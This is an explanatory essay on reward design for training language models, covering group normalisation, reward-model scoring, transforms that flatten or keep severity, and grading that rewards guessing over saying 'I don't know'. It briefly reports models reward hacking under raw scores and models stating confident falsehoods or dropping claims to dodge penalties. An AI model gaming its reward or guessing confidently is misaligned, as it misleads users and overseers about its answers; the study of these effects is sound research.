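Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* that dividing by the spread also magnifies errors in reward-model scores. If eight answers are about equally good, most of the spread between their scores is error, and dividing by that spread makes the error as large as a real difference in quality would be.

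Li and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model with and without the division, using a reward model's scores. Leaving out the division raised the model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on a test of general helpfulness and from 61.1% to 68.1% on a creative-writing test. The answers also became slightly more varied. On mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference. These results concern quality and diversity, but the argument also applies to severity. With the division, a group of harmless answers with slightly noisy scores can change the policy as much as a group that contains a catastrophe.

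Ge and Liang (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, prove that dividing by the spread speeds up learning under mild conditions, because it acts like a step size that adapts to each prompt. The gain depends on prompts differing from one another, and in tests on models with seven billion parameters, they found no statistically significant difference between the normalisation schemes. Their argument is about how quickly a policy improves its score on mathematics problems, where all wrong answers are equally bad.

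### Normalising several rewards separately

Many systems add several rewards together, such as one for a correct answer and one for correct formatting, and then normalise the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chip company NVIDIA, shows that this can hide differences between answers. Suppose each prompt gets two answers, and each answer is scored on two rewards worth 0 or 1. The two answers' totals might be (0, 1), (0, 2) or (1, 2). Normalising turns all three pairs into (-0.71, +0.71), so when the other answer fails completely, an answer that satisfies both requirements gets the same credit as an answer that satisfies only one.

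GDPO normalises each reward separately, adds up the results and then normalises the sums over the whole batch. Before that last step, (0, 1) still gives (-0.71, +0.71), but (0, 2) gives (-1.41, +1.41).

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on three kinds of task. In the first, small language models learned to call software tools in a required format. Over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had an average accuracy of 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it formatted 80.7% of its answers correctly with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. For a model twice that size, GDPO improved accuracy by 1.7 percentage points and correct formatting by 0.6.

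In the second, models had to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. On a set of competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and 6.5% of its answers exceeded the limit with GDPO, against 10.8% with GRPO. The model scored 29.8% before this training, so on these problems GDPO mostly avoided the loss of accuracy that GRPO caused while shortening the answers. On programming problems, with rewards for passing tests and staying short, the share of tests passed was 1 to 3 percentage points higher with GDPO than with GRPO.

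They also tried GRPO without the division, which gives rewards of (0, 1) and (0, 2) different advantages, (-0.5, +0.5) and (-1, +1). But in the tool-calling task, 0% of the model's answers were correctly formatted, and its average accuracy was 29.3%, slightly below ordinary GRPO's. In Wang's experiments, by contrast, dropping the division was the best repair. GDPO's approach has a mixed record too. A version of it reached only 31.2% in Wang's household tasks, compared with 49.5% for standard GRPO without the prediction reward, so neither change is a safe default.

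None of the tasks in the GDPO study involved harm. If a designer puts all harm into a single reward and normalises it separately, the size of a lone failure still cancels out. Weighting that reward more heavily would strengthen the push against all harm, including minor failures. If the designer adds the rewards up before normalising, the weights no longer work as intended. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* that changing the weight of one penalty then also changes the relative influence of all the other terms.

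Separate normalisation becomes more useful if the designer splits severity into several signals. Suppose the group of eight gets three pass-fail rewards, one for success, one for avoiding serious harm or worse, and one for avoiding catastrophe. Normalising each reward and adding the results gives each success an advantage of +1.83, each minor failure -0.04, the serious harm -2.20 and the catastrophe -5.03. The outcomes are in the right order, and no advantage is large enough to threaten stability. But the gaps still depend on how rare each outcome is in the group, so the designer has to choose weights that make the gaps reflect severity.

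## Can a reward model tell a bad answer from a catastrophic one?

In the examples so far, a designer wrote down the four rewards, so the difference between -1 and -1000 existed until a later step removed it. A reward model instead learns its scores from people's comparisons of answers. It can learn that a catastrophic answer is worse than a bad one if its training data contain comparisons between the two, but standard training doesn't teach it how much worse.

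### Scores that measure agreement

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that dates from 1952. If two answers have scores r_a and r_b, it gives the probability that a person prefers the first:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r_a − r_b)

Here σ is the sigmoid. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a gap of 2 means 88% and a gap of 5 means 99.3%. Developers train the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising

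loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Each label records only which answer someone preferred, so the gap between two scores that best fits the data depends on how consistently people agree, not on how much harm is at stake. Suppose people compare each of the four outcomes with the next worse one and choose the milder one 99% of the time. The best-fitting gap is then ln 99, or about 4.6, for all three pairs. If the success scores 0, the minor failure scores -4.6, the serious harm -9.2 and the catastrophe -13.8. The catastrophe is now only three times as far below the success as the minor failure is, compared with 500 times on the designer's scale.

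If everyone agrees on which answer is better, no finite gap between the scores fits perfectly, so the loss keeps pushing them apart. The strength of the push is σ(−gap). It approaches its maximum of 1 when the network scores the worse answer far above the better one, is 0.5 when the scores are equal, and falls to 0.0067 at a gap of 5. At that gap, the network learns almost nothing more from the pair, whether the worse answer was rude or lethal.

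### Pairs that set one failure against another

If the data only compare successes with failures, they don't determine how the failures rank against each other. With 99% agreement that the success is better in every pair, the minor failure and the catastrophe get the same score, 4.6 points below the success.

With unanimous labels, a reward model can even score a catastrophe above a minor failure. Suppose each outcome's score can be adjusted separately, and minor failures appear in 100 times as many success-failure pairs as catastrophes. Training then lowers the minor failure's score more often, and the catastrophe's score gradually settles about 4.6 points higher (the natural logarithm of 100). Adding pairs that compare the two failures directly corrects the order, given enough training. A real network shares parameters between answers, so it may also learn from other examples that the catastrophe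 is worse, but the success-failure pairs don't require it to.

Safety data often include comparisons between two unsafe answers. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on an earlier family of language models, reports that both answers were unsafe in 35% of its safety comparisons, both were safe in 47%, and a safe answer was preferred to an unsafe one in 18%. About a third of the comparisons could therefore train the reward model to rank failures. Catastrophic answers will still be scarce in such data if the models that wrote the answers rarely produce them.

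Reward models may judge rare failures less reliably. In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) used reward models to choose among many attempts at competition mathematics problems. On most problems, the highest-scoring wrong answer had come up fewer than five times. The reward models also switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one more often as the number of attempts grew.

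Li and colleagues suspect that the cause is training on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, which cover only a small part of what a model might write. Some of the pattern may be chance, because when a problem has many different rare wrong answers, one of them is more likely to score highest. A rare slip in algebra is not a catastrophe, but catastrophic answers are usually rare too, so a reward model with this weakness could overrate them.

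### Margin labels

Annotators often record how strongly they prefer an answer, and most developers discard that information. According to Lambert, the usual practice reduces ratings to "chosen" and "rejected". Meta tried to keep more of it in *Llama 2*, whose annotators used four ratings, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. The reward model's loss subtracted a margin m that grew with the rating:

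loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

The margin moves the point where the push fades. In Lambert's example, two answers rated 5 and 2 have a margin of 3. The table shows how such a margin changes the strength of the push.

| Gap between scores | Push without a margin | Push with a margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0009 |

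When two scores are 5 apart, the margin strengthens the push to separate them further by a factor of about 18. It encourages a wider gap where people saw a bigger difference between the answers, but it doesn't set the exact size of that gap.

In *Llama 2*, the margin improved the helpfulness reward model's accuracy, especially on pairs with clear differences. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that the next generation dropped the margin because its gains had shrunk as the data grew. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that margins improved preference modelling when applied to all the data, but brought only minor gains on pairs with an already strong preference. Lambert concludes that margins have not become standard.

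These results don't settle whether margins help with severity. Accuracy measures only whether the better answer scores higher, so a margin could double the distance between a minor failure and a catastrophe without changing accuracy. The highest rating is also only "significantly better", which describes a success compared with either a serious harm or a catastrophe, so both pairs get the same margin. To match the designer's numbers, the margins between neighbouring outcomes would have to be 2, 9 and 990, and scores that far apart would bring back the instability that leads engineers to clip rewards.

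### Flattening the top without flattening the bottom

Even after a reward model has scored an answer, the training code can still remove differences between failures. Two common transformations subtract the score of a reference answer and then apply either a sigmoid or the logarithm of a sigmoid. For answers that score far below the reference, the sigmoid gives nearly the same value, close to zero, while the logarithm of the sigmoid keeps falling as the score falls.

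| Score minus reference score | Sigmoid | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 0.99995 | -0.00005 |
| +5 | 0.9933 | -0.0067 |
| 0 | 0.5 | -0.69 |
| -5 | 0.0067 | -5.0 |
| -10 | 0.00005 | -10.0 |

The sigmoid flattens both ends. The log-sigmoid flattens only the top, and far below the reference it almost equals the original difference.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive the log-sigmoid from a definition of success. They call an answer good if a person would prefer it to the reference answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is

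P(good) = σ(r − r_ref).

The goal is for training to scale each answer's starting probability in proportion to P(good)^(1/β), where β controls the strength of the effect. The best policy under a drift penalty of weight β multiplies each starting probability by exp(reward/β), so the reward that achieves this goal is log P(good), which is the log-sigmoid.

The effect on good answers is large. Suppose people prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With β at 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second answer relative to the first by about 10. With the log-sigmoid, the factor is 1.01. At the bottom, the log-sigmoid preserves nearly the whole difference. It makes an answer at -10 about 147 times less likely relative to one at -5, compared with a factor of 1.007 for the sigmoid. (A weaker penalty reduces this contrast. At a β of 0.005, the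 sigmoid's factor rises to about 3.8, though it is still only about 1.01 between scores of -10 and -15.)

Wang and colleagues tested the transformation by training a small language model with PPO to be helpful or harmless. At every distance from the starting model, the log-sigmoid version won more comparisons than the version trained on raw scores. It also produced fewer answers with very high or very low scores. The drop in very low scores bears on severity, but the scores came from the same reward model used in training, so it isn't independent evidence of less harm.

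Setting the reference score to zero for every prompt gave worse results than using raw scores, because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. For harmlessness, the researchers used the score of a canned refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they used the 85th percentile of the scores given to the starting model's answers.

A ceiling on each score also keeps helpfulness from offsetting harm. Suppose an answer scores 10 above the reference on helpfulness and 10 below it on harmlessness. If training adds the raw scores, the answer gets 0, the same as one that matches the reference on both. If training adds the log-sigmoid of each score instead, the first answer gets -10.0 and the matching one gets -1.4. The first answer's helpfulness term is already close to its maximum of 0, so even more helpfulness would do almost nothing to offset the harm.

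The log-sigmoid also preserves the reward model's mistakes at the bottom of the scale. In the earlier example, a reward model scored a correct answer about Wimbledon at -19.3. A log-sigmoid passes nearly all of that error on to the policy, whereas a sigmoid hides it along with any real difference in severity.

The logit, the inverse of the sigmoid function, can recover the original score from a sigmoid's output unless rounding has already reduced that output to zero. The logit turns 0.0067 back into -5 and 0.00005 back into about -10. For *Llama 2*, Meta applied it to scores between 0 and 1 and normalised the results before training with PPO.

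Another step in the same system could give a harmful answer a high score. Training used the safety score for prompts that Meta had tagged as risky and for answers with a safety score below 0.15, and the helpfulness score for everything else. The threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe answers in Meta's test set. One answer, which explained how to set up a Ponzi scheme, scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. Because 0.21 is above the threshold, training would have used the helpfulness score on an untagged prompt and treated the answer as excellent.

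### Does a limit on high scores need a matching floor?

Fu and colleagues' argument against very high rewards does not by itself justify the sigmoid's flat bottom. When they tested bounds directly, they limited only high scores, for example by replacing any score above 5 with 5.

Another part of Fu and colleagues' argument does apply to the bottom of the reward range. PPO's critic learns by minimising squared errors, so a huge reward of either sign can disrupt it. They prove that if every reward has an absolute value below 1, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)². But the proof needs only this limit on the rewards, and dividing them all by a large enough constant would also meet it.

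In the researchers' comparison of ways to reshape scores, the log-sigmoid had a win rate of 47.6%, compared with 70.8% for the sigmoid. This is evidence against using the log-sigmoid as a general method. But the two methods used different reference scores, so the shape of the curve may not explain the whole gap.

In later tests on four base models, training on raw scores led to reward hacking in three and no evident collapse in the fourth. The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which has no critic, as expected if much of its benefit comes from keeping the critic stable. It also did little to improve the best model reached during training. Its main advantage was that performance stayed high for longer, so it mattered less when training stopped. All these tests measured the quality of ordinary chat answers, so they don't show how much harm the sigmoid's flat bottom does when some answers are dangerous.

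### Can models rank wrong answers?

Keeping low scores apart is useful only if their order is right. In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can tell which of two wrong answers is worse. They chose four tasks in which a program or another model could measure how wrong an answer was. In one, the model had to find the shortest path through a network. If the shortest path has length 5, an answer of 8 is less wrong than an answer of 11. In the others, the model had to fill in three missing facts, write biographies and answer commonsense questions.

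Three language models each answered every question ten times. The researchers removed the correct answers and asked the same models to judge the rest, either by comparing two answers or by scoring each from 0 to 5. GPT-4o was the best judge, and its accuracy depended heavily on which pairs the researchers counted.

| How GPT-4o judged the pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 56.2% |
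| Direct comparison, keeping only verdicts that survived swapping the order | 62.4% |
| Scores, keeping the half of pairs with the largest gaps | 64.1% |
| Scores, keeping the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps | 70.9% |

The best result is 20.9 percentage points above chance, but it covers only the pairs that the judge separated most easily. The average across methods and judges was 55.3%. Results were much worse when the researchers counted every pair, mainly because the judges often saturated the reward by giving the same score to answers that were unequally wrong.

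The judges date from 2024 or earlier. Models that were better at a task also tended to be better at ranking wrong answers to it, so today's much stronger models would probably do better on this test. The experiment also used general language models as judges rather than trained reward models, and it measured error rather than harm.

Yao and colleagues then trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 4,000 pairs of wrong answers, using Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The answers that were still wrong scored 0.074 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Surprisingly, the share of correct answers also rose, by 4.5 percentage points. In one version of the shortest-path task, it rose from 14.2% to 29.2%.

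These gains are weak evidence that the model learned about severity. They hardly depended on how accurate the rankings were, and on the shortest-path task, perfect rankings produced fewer correct answers than GPT-4o's imperfect ones. Training on ordinary pairs of right and wrong answers also made the remaining errors milder. On the three tasks where the researchers tried both, the best average improvement was 0.090 with ordinary pairs and about 0.07 with pairs of wrong answers.

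### Can they rank violations by severity?

*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that learns about harm more directly. It reads a conversation together with written safety guidelines and scores how well the last answer complies. To teach it severity, the researchers had a language model list kinds of violation within a category, such as violence, and rank them from most to least severe. The language model then wrote guidelines that banned only the worst few kinds, and stricter ones that banned more.

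The same conversation appears under a strict guideline and a lenient one. A mild violation breaks only the strict guideline, while a severe one breaks both, so the reward model has to learn how severe each answer is. Because the generated guidelines did not always have the intended effect, the researchers kept a pair only if at least 95% of the answers that violated the lenient guideline also violated the strict one. In a manual check of 100 of these pairs, 85% had the intended order.

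The next table shows how often several models ranked a pair correctly. The first two tests compare guidelines for the same conversation, and the third compares two answers.

| Model | Guidelines, BeaverTails data | Guidelines, WildGuardMix data | Two answers, Safe-RLHF data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 65.1% | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 64.0% | 58.0% | 59.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60.5% | 59.8% | 64.2% |
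| New model without either kind of added data | 58.3% | 57.4% | 66.1% |
| New model with severity pairs only | 76.2% | 65.7% | 76.6% |
| New model with all added data | 78.2% | 64.8% | 76.3% |

Adding severity pairs raised accuracy on all three tests, so a reward model can learn at least part of the order of severity when its training data contain it. The test pairs came from the same process or dataset as the training pairs, which makes the task easier. Even so, the full model got nearly a quarter of the answer pairs wrong.

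Jiang and colleagues also used the reward model to train a language model under five sets of guidelines. Training with it usually gave the best balance between safety and helpfulness, often because the language model refused less rather than because it was safer. For an Arab publisher's guidelines, one method of training with this reward model gave a safety score of 0.766 and a helpfulness score of 4.75. Using a general language model as the reward model gave 0.916 and 3.8. These averages don't show whether the worst answers became rarer.

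One of the training methods may have removed differences in severity again by multiplying a safety score between 0 and 1 by a helpfulness score. If helpfulness is 5, safety scores of 0.01 and 0.0001 give rewards of 0.05 and 0.0005, which are nearly equal. The other method used the logarithm of the ratio between two answers' rewards, which keeps such differences large.

### Errors that ranking accuracy misses

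Developers usually judge reward models by ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. This measure counts every mistake equally. Suppose ten of a test's 1,000 pairs compare a minor failure with a catastrophe. A reward model that gets only those ten wrong has an accuracy of 99%. Another gets those ten right but ranks a minor failure above a success in 50 other pairs, so its accuracy is 95%. Most developers would choose the first model, even though it scores the catastrophe higher in all ten pairs.

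Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, also object to counting all mistakes equally, but their concern is which mistakes slow down training. An answer that scores below the policy's current average usually becomes less likely, so a small error in its score matters little. Their "harm-aware" accuracy therefore ignores a mistake if the worse answer still scores below that average.

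The researchers trained four language models with 13 reward models each and used a separate reward model to measure how much the language models improved. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy did. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so neither measure reliably predicts the results of training.

"Harm" in harm-aware accuracy means harm to the progress of training, and the measure can fail to count cases where a reward model scores a catastrophe above a minor failure. Suppose the policy's average score is 0, and a reward model gives a minor failure -6 and a catastrophe -5. Harm-aware accuracy counts no mistake, because both answers score below average and should become rarer. Yet with a drift penalty of weight 1, training multiplies the odds of the catastrophe relative to the minor failure by 2.7.

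Shang and colleagues assume that true rewards lie between -1 and 1, so a rare bad answer can never lower the average reward much. On the designer's scale, one catastrophe in 1,000 answers lowers the average by about a point. A measure suited to that scale would weight each mistake by the difference in severity between the two answers. In the test of 1,000 pairs, the ten mistakes about catastrophes would then count for 9,990 points and the 50 milder mistakes for 100.

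### Datasets that label severity

Such weights require labels for how severe each answer is. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, provide them for a set of 265,000 questions and answers, which more than 28 annotators labelled with help from AI. Unsafe answers fall into three levels:

- Minor harm has small, short-lived effects on individuals, who recover without outside help.
- Moderate harm usually breaks the law and needs a response from professionals or the government. It may seriously harm individuals or have limited effects on groups.
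- Severe harm often affects whole groups, lasts a long time and needs national or international resources for recovery.

The researchers trained a classifier on these labels. It separated safe from unsafe answers with 93% accuracy, but was less reliable at judging severity. It correctly identified 47% of the minor cases, 85% of the moderate ones and 64% of the severe ones. More than a third of the severe cases were labeled as milder or safe. A reward based on this classifier would often understate the severity of the answers that a designer most wants to prevent.

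Ji and colleagues trained their cost model, the reward model that scores harm, on comparisons and on labels that marked each answer only as harmful or harmless, not on the three levels. Its scores still followed people's safety ratings fairly closely, which suggests that a model can learn something about the degree of harm from comparisons alone.

Severity labels also depend on the rules used to assign them. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports that some of the dataset's safety labels flipped when checked against a stricter rubric, mostly in borderline cases where an answer neutrally presented facts that could help someone cause harm. The severity scale is coarse too, with only three levels. An accident that needs a national response and a disaster that kills millions both count as severe, so a reward built directly on these labels would give them the same score.

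## Why do language models guess when a wrong answer costs no more than silence?

Some training doesn't need a reward model because a program can compare each answer with the correct one. The program usually gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" and a confident falsehood both get the lowest possible score, even though only the falsehood is misleading.

### What a guess is worth

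Suppose a model's best answer has a probability p of being right. Under pass-fail grading, giving that answer earns p points on average and declining earns 0, so guessing gives a higher expected score whenever p is above zero. A model that knows nothing about someone's birthday still has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right with any date, so naming one scores better on average than declining. Such guesses are the most ordinary example of the gambles that a reward floor encourages.

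If a wrong answer costs c points, a guess earns on average

p − c(1 − p),

which is above zero only if p exceeds c/(1 + c). To make guessing pay only above some threshold t, the grader has to charge

c = t/(1 − t).

A wrong answer loses 1 point at a confidence threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75%, 9 points at 90% and 999 points at 99.9%.

On the scale of the four-outcome example, declining to answer might count as a minor failure (-1) and a false answer as a serious harm (-10). A guess is then worth making only if its chance of being right is above 82%. After clipping, both outcomes score -1, so a guess is worth making if it has any chance of being right.

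### The case against pass-fail benchmarks

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this arithmetic in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to explain why models keep stating falsehoods. They argue that the falsehoods first arise in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate text, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

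Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" when it is uncertain. Kalai and colleagues think this training often fails to do so because developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and most benchmarks give no credit for that answer. They prove that under pass-fail grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probability the model assigns to each answer being correct.

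"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines how ten popular benchmarks assign scores. Nine use pass-fail grading and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, and its grading instructions suggest that an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing falsehoods.

The survey is small, and a benchmark is not a training reward. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post announcing the paper, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause the falsehoods. They influence models through developers, who want high scores. The post compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the other three apply different penalties to them.

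| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions, no charge | 22 | 24 |
| Points with a charge of 1 | -4 | -51 |
| Points with a charge of 3 | -56 | -201 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher than the other model on accuracy alone. Per 100 questions, it attempted 51 more, but got only two more right and 49 more wrong. With a penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer, o4-mini would score lower than the other model. With a penalty of 1 point, both would score lower than a model that declined every question.

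The two models differ in many ways besides their willingness to guess, so the comparison can't show that a reward made one guess more than the other. Long reasoning by itself doesn't seem to make models guess either. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that the earlier reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined questions more often than GPT-4o did.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a penalty for wrong answers to existing benchmarks and stating the confidence threshold for answering in each question's instructions. (They give the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but their formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering raises the expected score when confidence is above 67%.) If the threshold is hidden, a cautious model scores better than one that guesses freely at some thresholds and worse at others. Stating the threshold lets one model do well at all of them by answering more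 often at 50% than at 90%, and testers can check whether it adjusts.

### Training with three rewards instead of two

The benchmark argument lacks direct evidence, which training experiments provide. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained two language models with GRPO to answer factual questions and varied the reward. The binary version gave +1 for a right answer and -1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The three-valued version changed only the score for abstaining, from -1 to 0.

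The two rewards differ most on questions that the model can't answer. If a group of eight contains two abstentions and six wrong answers, the binary reward gives all eight -1, so the group provides no training signal for GRPO. With the three-valued reward, each abstention gets an advantage of +1.62 and each wrong answer gets -0.54. When a group also contains right answers, abstaining scores above the group's average only if wrong answers outnumber right ones. Comparing answers within a group therefore applies the 50% threshold without anyone estimating the model's confidence.

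Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of -0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining. When a right answer gets +1, a wrong one gets -1 and abstaining gets a, guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining if the probability of being right is above (1 + a)/2. The table compares these thresholds with the behaviour of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that could consult retrieved documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Guessing pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
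|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| -1 (binary) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| -0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

As the threshold rises, the model abstains more and makes fewer errors, as the formula predicts. Moving from the binary reward to the three-valued one halved the wrong answers and lowered the share of right answers by 3.7 percentage points. On the hardest questions, which almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-valued reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the one trained with the binary reward was wrong nearly every time.

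The best reward for abstaining depends on how bad an error is. Wei and colleagues prefer a reward of 0 because it gave the largest difference between right and wrong answers, a measure that subtracts 1 point per error. If each error subtracted 3 points instead, the model that got +0.5 for abstaining would score higher than the one that got 0, with 3.1 points per 100 questions against -1.6.

Without retrieved documents, training with the binary reward raised the Llama model's error rate across four benchmarks from 53.1% to 63.3%. Its share of right answers also rose, from 32.1% to 36.7%, and it stopped abstaining. The three-valued reward cut errors to 20.5%, but the model left nearly half the questions unanswered and got slightly fewer right than before training.

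### Saying less to avoid the penalty

Teaching a model to abstain can make it withhold answers it knows, but this side effect is avoidable. For comparison, Wei and colleagues used an older method, R-Tuning, which finds training questions the model got wrong in all 256 attempts and trains it to answer those with "I don't know". On school mathematics problems, which were not part of this training, the resulting model declined 91.3% and solved 2.4%, down from 83.0% before training. The model trained with three rewards declined only 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

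In a long answer, a model can avoid errors in a less obvious way than declining to answer, by leaving out doubtful claims. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models with GRPO. The reward was 1 if every sentence in an answer was supported by the documents supplied with the question or by well-established knowledge, and 0 otherwise.

This reward strongly favours brevity. Suppose each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others. An answer with 16 claims passes 44% of the time, and one with 8 passes 66%. In early runs with one of the models, answers became much shorter within a few training steps. Wang and colleagues then added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge.

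They compared this strict reward with others, including one that gave credit for covering a checklist of points a good answer to the question should contain. The results below are for Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model.

| Reward | Fully supported answers | Checklist coverage (0 to 1) | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Full support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
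| Coverage only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Mixture | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |

The strict reward nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers but made answers less complete. On the second model, an eight-billion-parameter Llama, it cut both coverage and the number of claims by more than half. It also lowered both models' scores on creative writing.

The mixture gives half a point for full support, up to 0.4 for coverage and 0.1 for beating a reference answer. It improved both support and coverage on both models, but support rose much less than under the strict reward. The support score still has a floor, because an answer with one unsupported sentence loses the same half point as an answer with twenty.

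### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures guessing with 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes two scores, one of which is a net score that adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and gives zero for abstentions. The net score runs from -100 to 100. Right and wrong answers carry equal weight, so a guess raises the score on average only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right.

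The second score, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, is

wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted).

It leaves out the questions the model got right and measures how often the model answered the rest incorrectly. The October figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

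| Model | Reasoning effort | Month | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | November | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | October | 4% |

A model can have a high guessing rate and still get most questions right. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score, 67, and gets 79% of the questions right. That implies it answers about 12% wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. A model with only 20% right and a guessing rate of 15% would also answer 12% of the questions wrong.

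These rates don't by themselves show which reward a model was trained on. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11% at high effort and 4% at medium effort, so the effort setting alone can change it a lot. The formula also counts confident mistakes as guesses. A model with high confidence in a wrong answer will give it even if errors are heavily penalized.

How often a model guesses can change a lot even when its knowledge hardly changes. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, with only a modest gain in accuracy. These figures aren't directly comparable with the November rates, because Artificial Analysis (2026) has since revised the test to remove public questions and ones that had become too easy.

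Pass-fail grading remains common. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes an index that combines nine tests. Five of them, which make up half of the index, give credit only for complete success. Another, on office automation, gives zero to any task in which the model violates a guardrail, so a violation scores no worse than getting nothing done. On a separate knowledge test, accuracy counts for 10% of the index and avoiding wrong guesses for 5%.

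### What changes when the wrong answer is a catastrophe

Wrong answers and abstentions are the best-measured case of two failures getting the same score even though one is worse, because both are common and easy to tell apart. Wei and colleagues could change one number in the reward and count how often each outcome occurred. Their Llama model was wrong 43.5% of the time before training, so most groups of answers contained some errors it could learn from.

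A catastrophic answer may be too rare for this to work. Suppose a model recommends drug doses and loses 1,000 points for a wrong one. It should answer only if it is more than 99.9% sure. If its answers are right 99.5% of the time, answering loses about 4 points on average, so it should decline. But in a group with four answers and four abstentions, all four answers have a 98% chance of being right. GRPO's division by the spread then has the same effect as in the safety-check example, and on average training pushes the model to answer, even though the reward includes the full penalty.

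Declining is also unusually safe in these tests. A model can refuse any factual question, and the grader can identify the refusal and give it a known score. But an agent halfway through changing a hospital's computer systems may have no harmless way to stop, so a designer can't just give inaction a neutral score.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty doesn't distinguish between errors of different sizes. They suggest that the ideal penalty might reflect the likely harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. A three-valued reward scores silence above a wrong answer, but it still gives -1 both to an answer with a wrong birthday and to one that recommends a lethal dose.

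## What changed when safety training graded violations by severity?

Many developers train language models to handle harmful requests using a reward that gives every unsafe answer a 0, whether it contains an insult or instructions for a weapon. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI used a reward that partly accounts for a violation's severity, and the model's unsafe answers were milder than its predecessor's. OpenAI changed several other parts of its safety training at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the grading contributed.

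### Rewards that score every unsafe answer alike

*AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple binary reward. When a request is harmful, a refusal earns a fixed number of points and any other answer earns none. A program detects refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I can't comply", so harmless advice without such a phrase scores no more than a dangerous answer. Answers also earn a separate bonus for correct format, so a dangerous answer in the right format scores higher than a harmless warning in the wrong one.

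*Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to look up written safety rules when they need them. A safe answer to a harmful request earns 1.5 and an unsafe one earns 0. Each faulty lookup subtracts 0.4, so an unsafe answer scores lower if the model mistypes a command, but not if the answer is more dangerous. A model that only pretends to have consulted the rules gets 0 even if its answer is safe.

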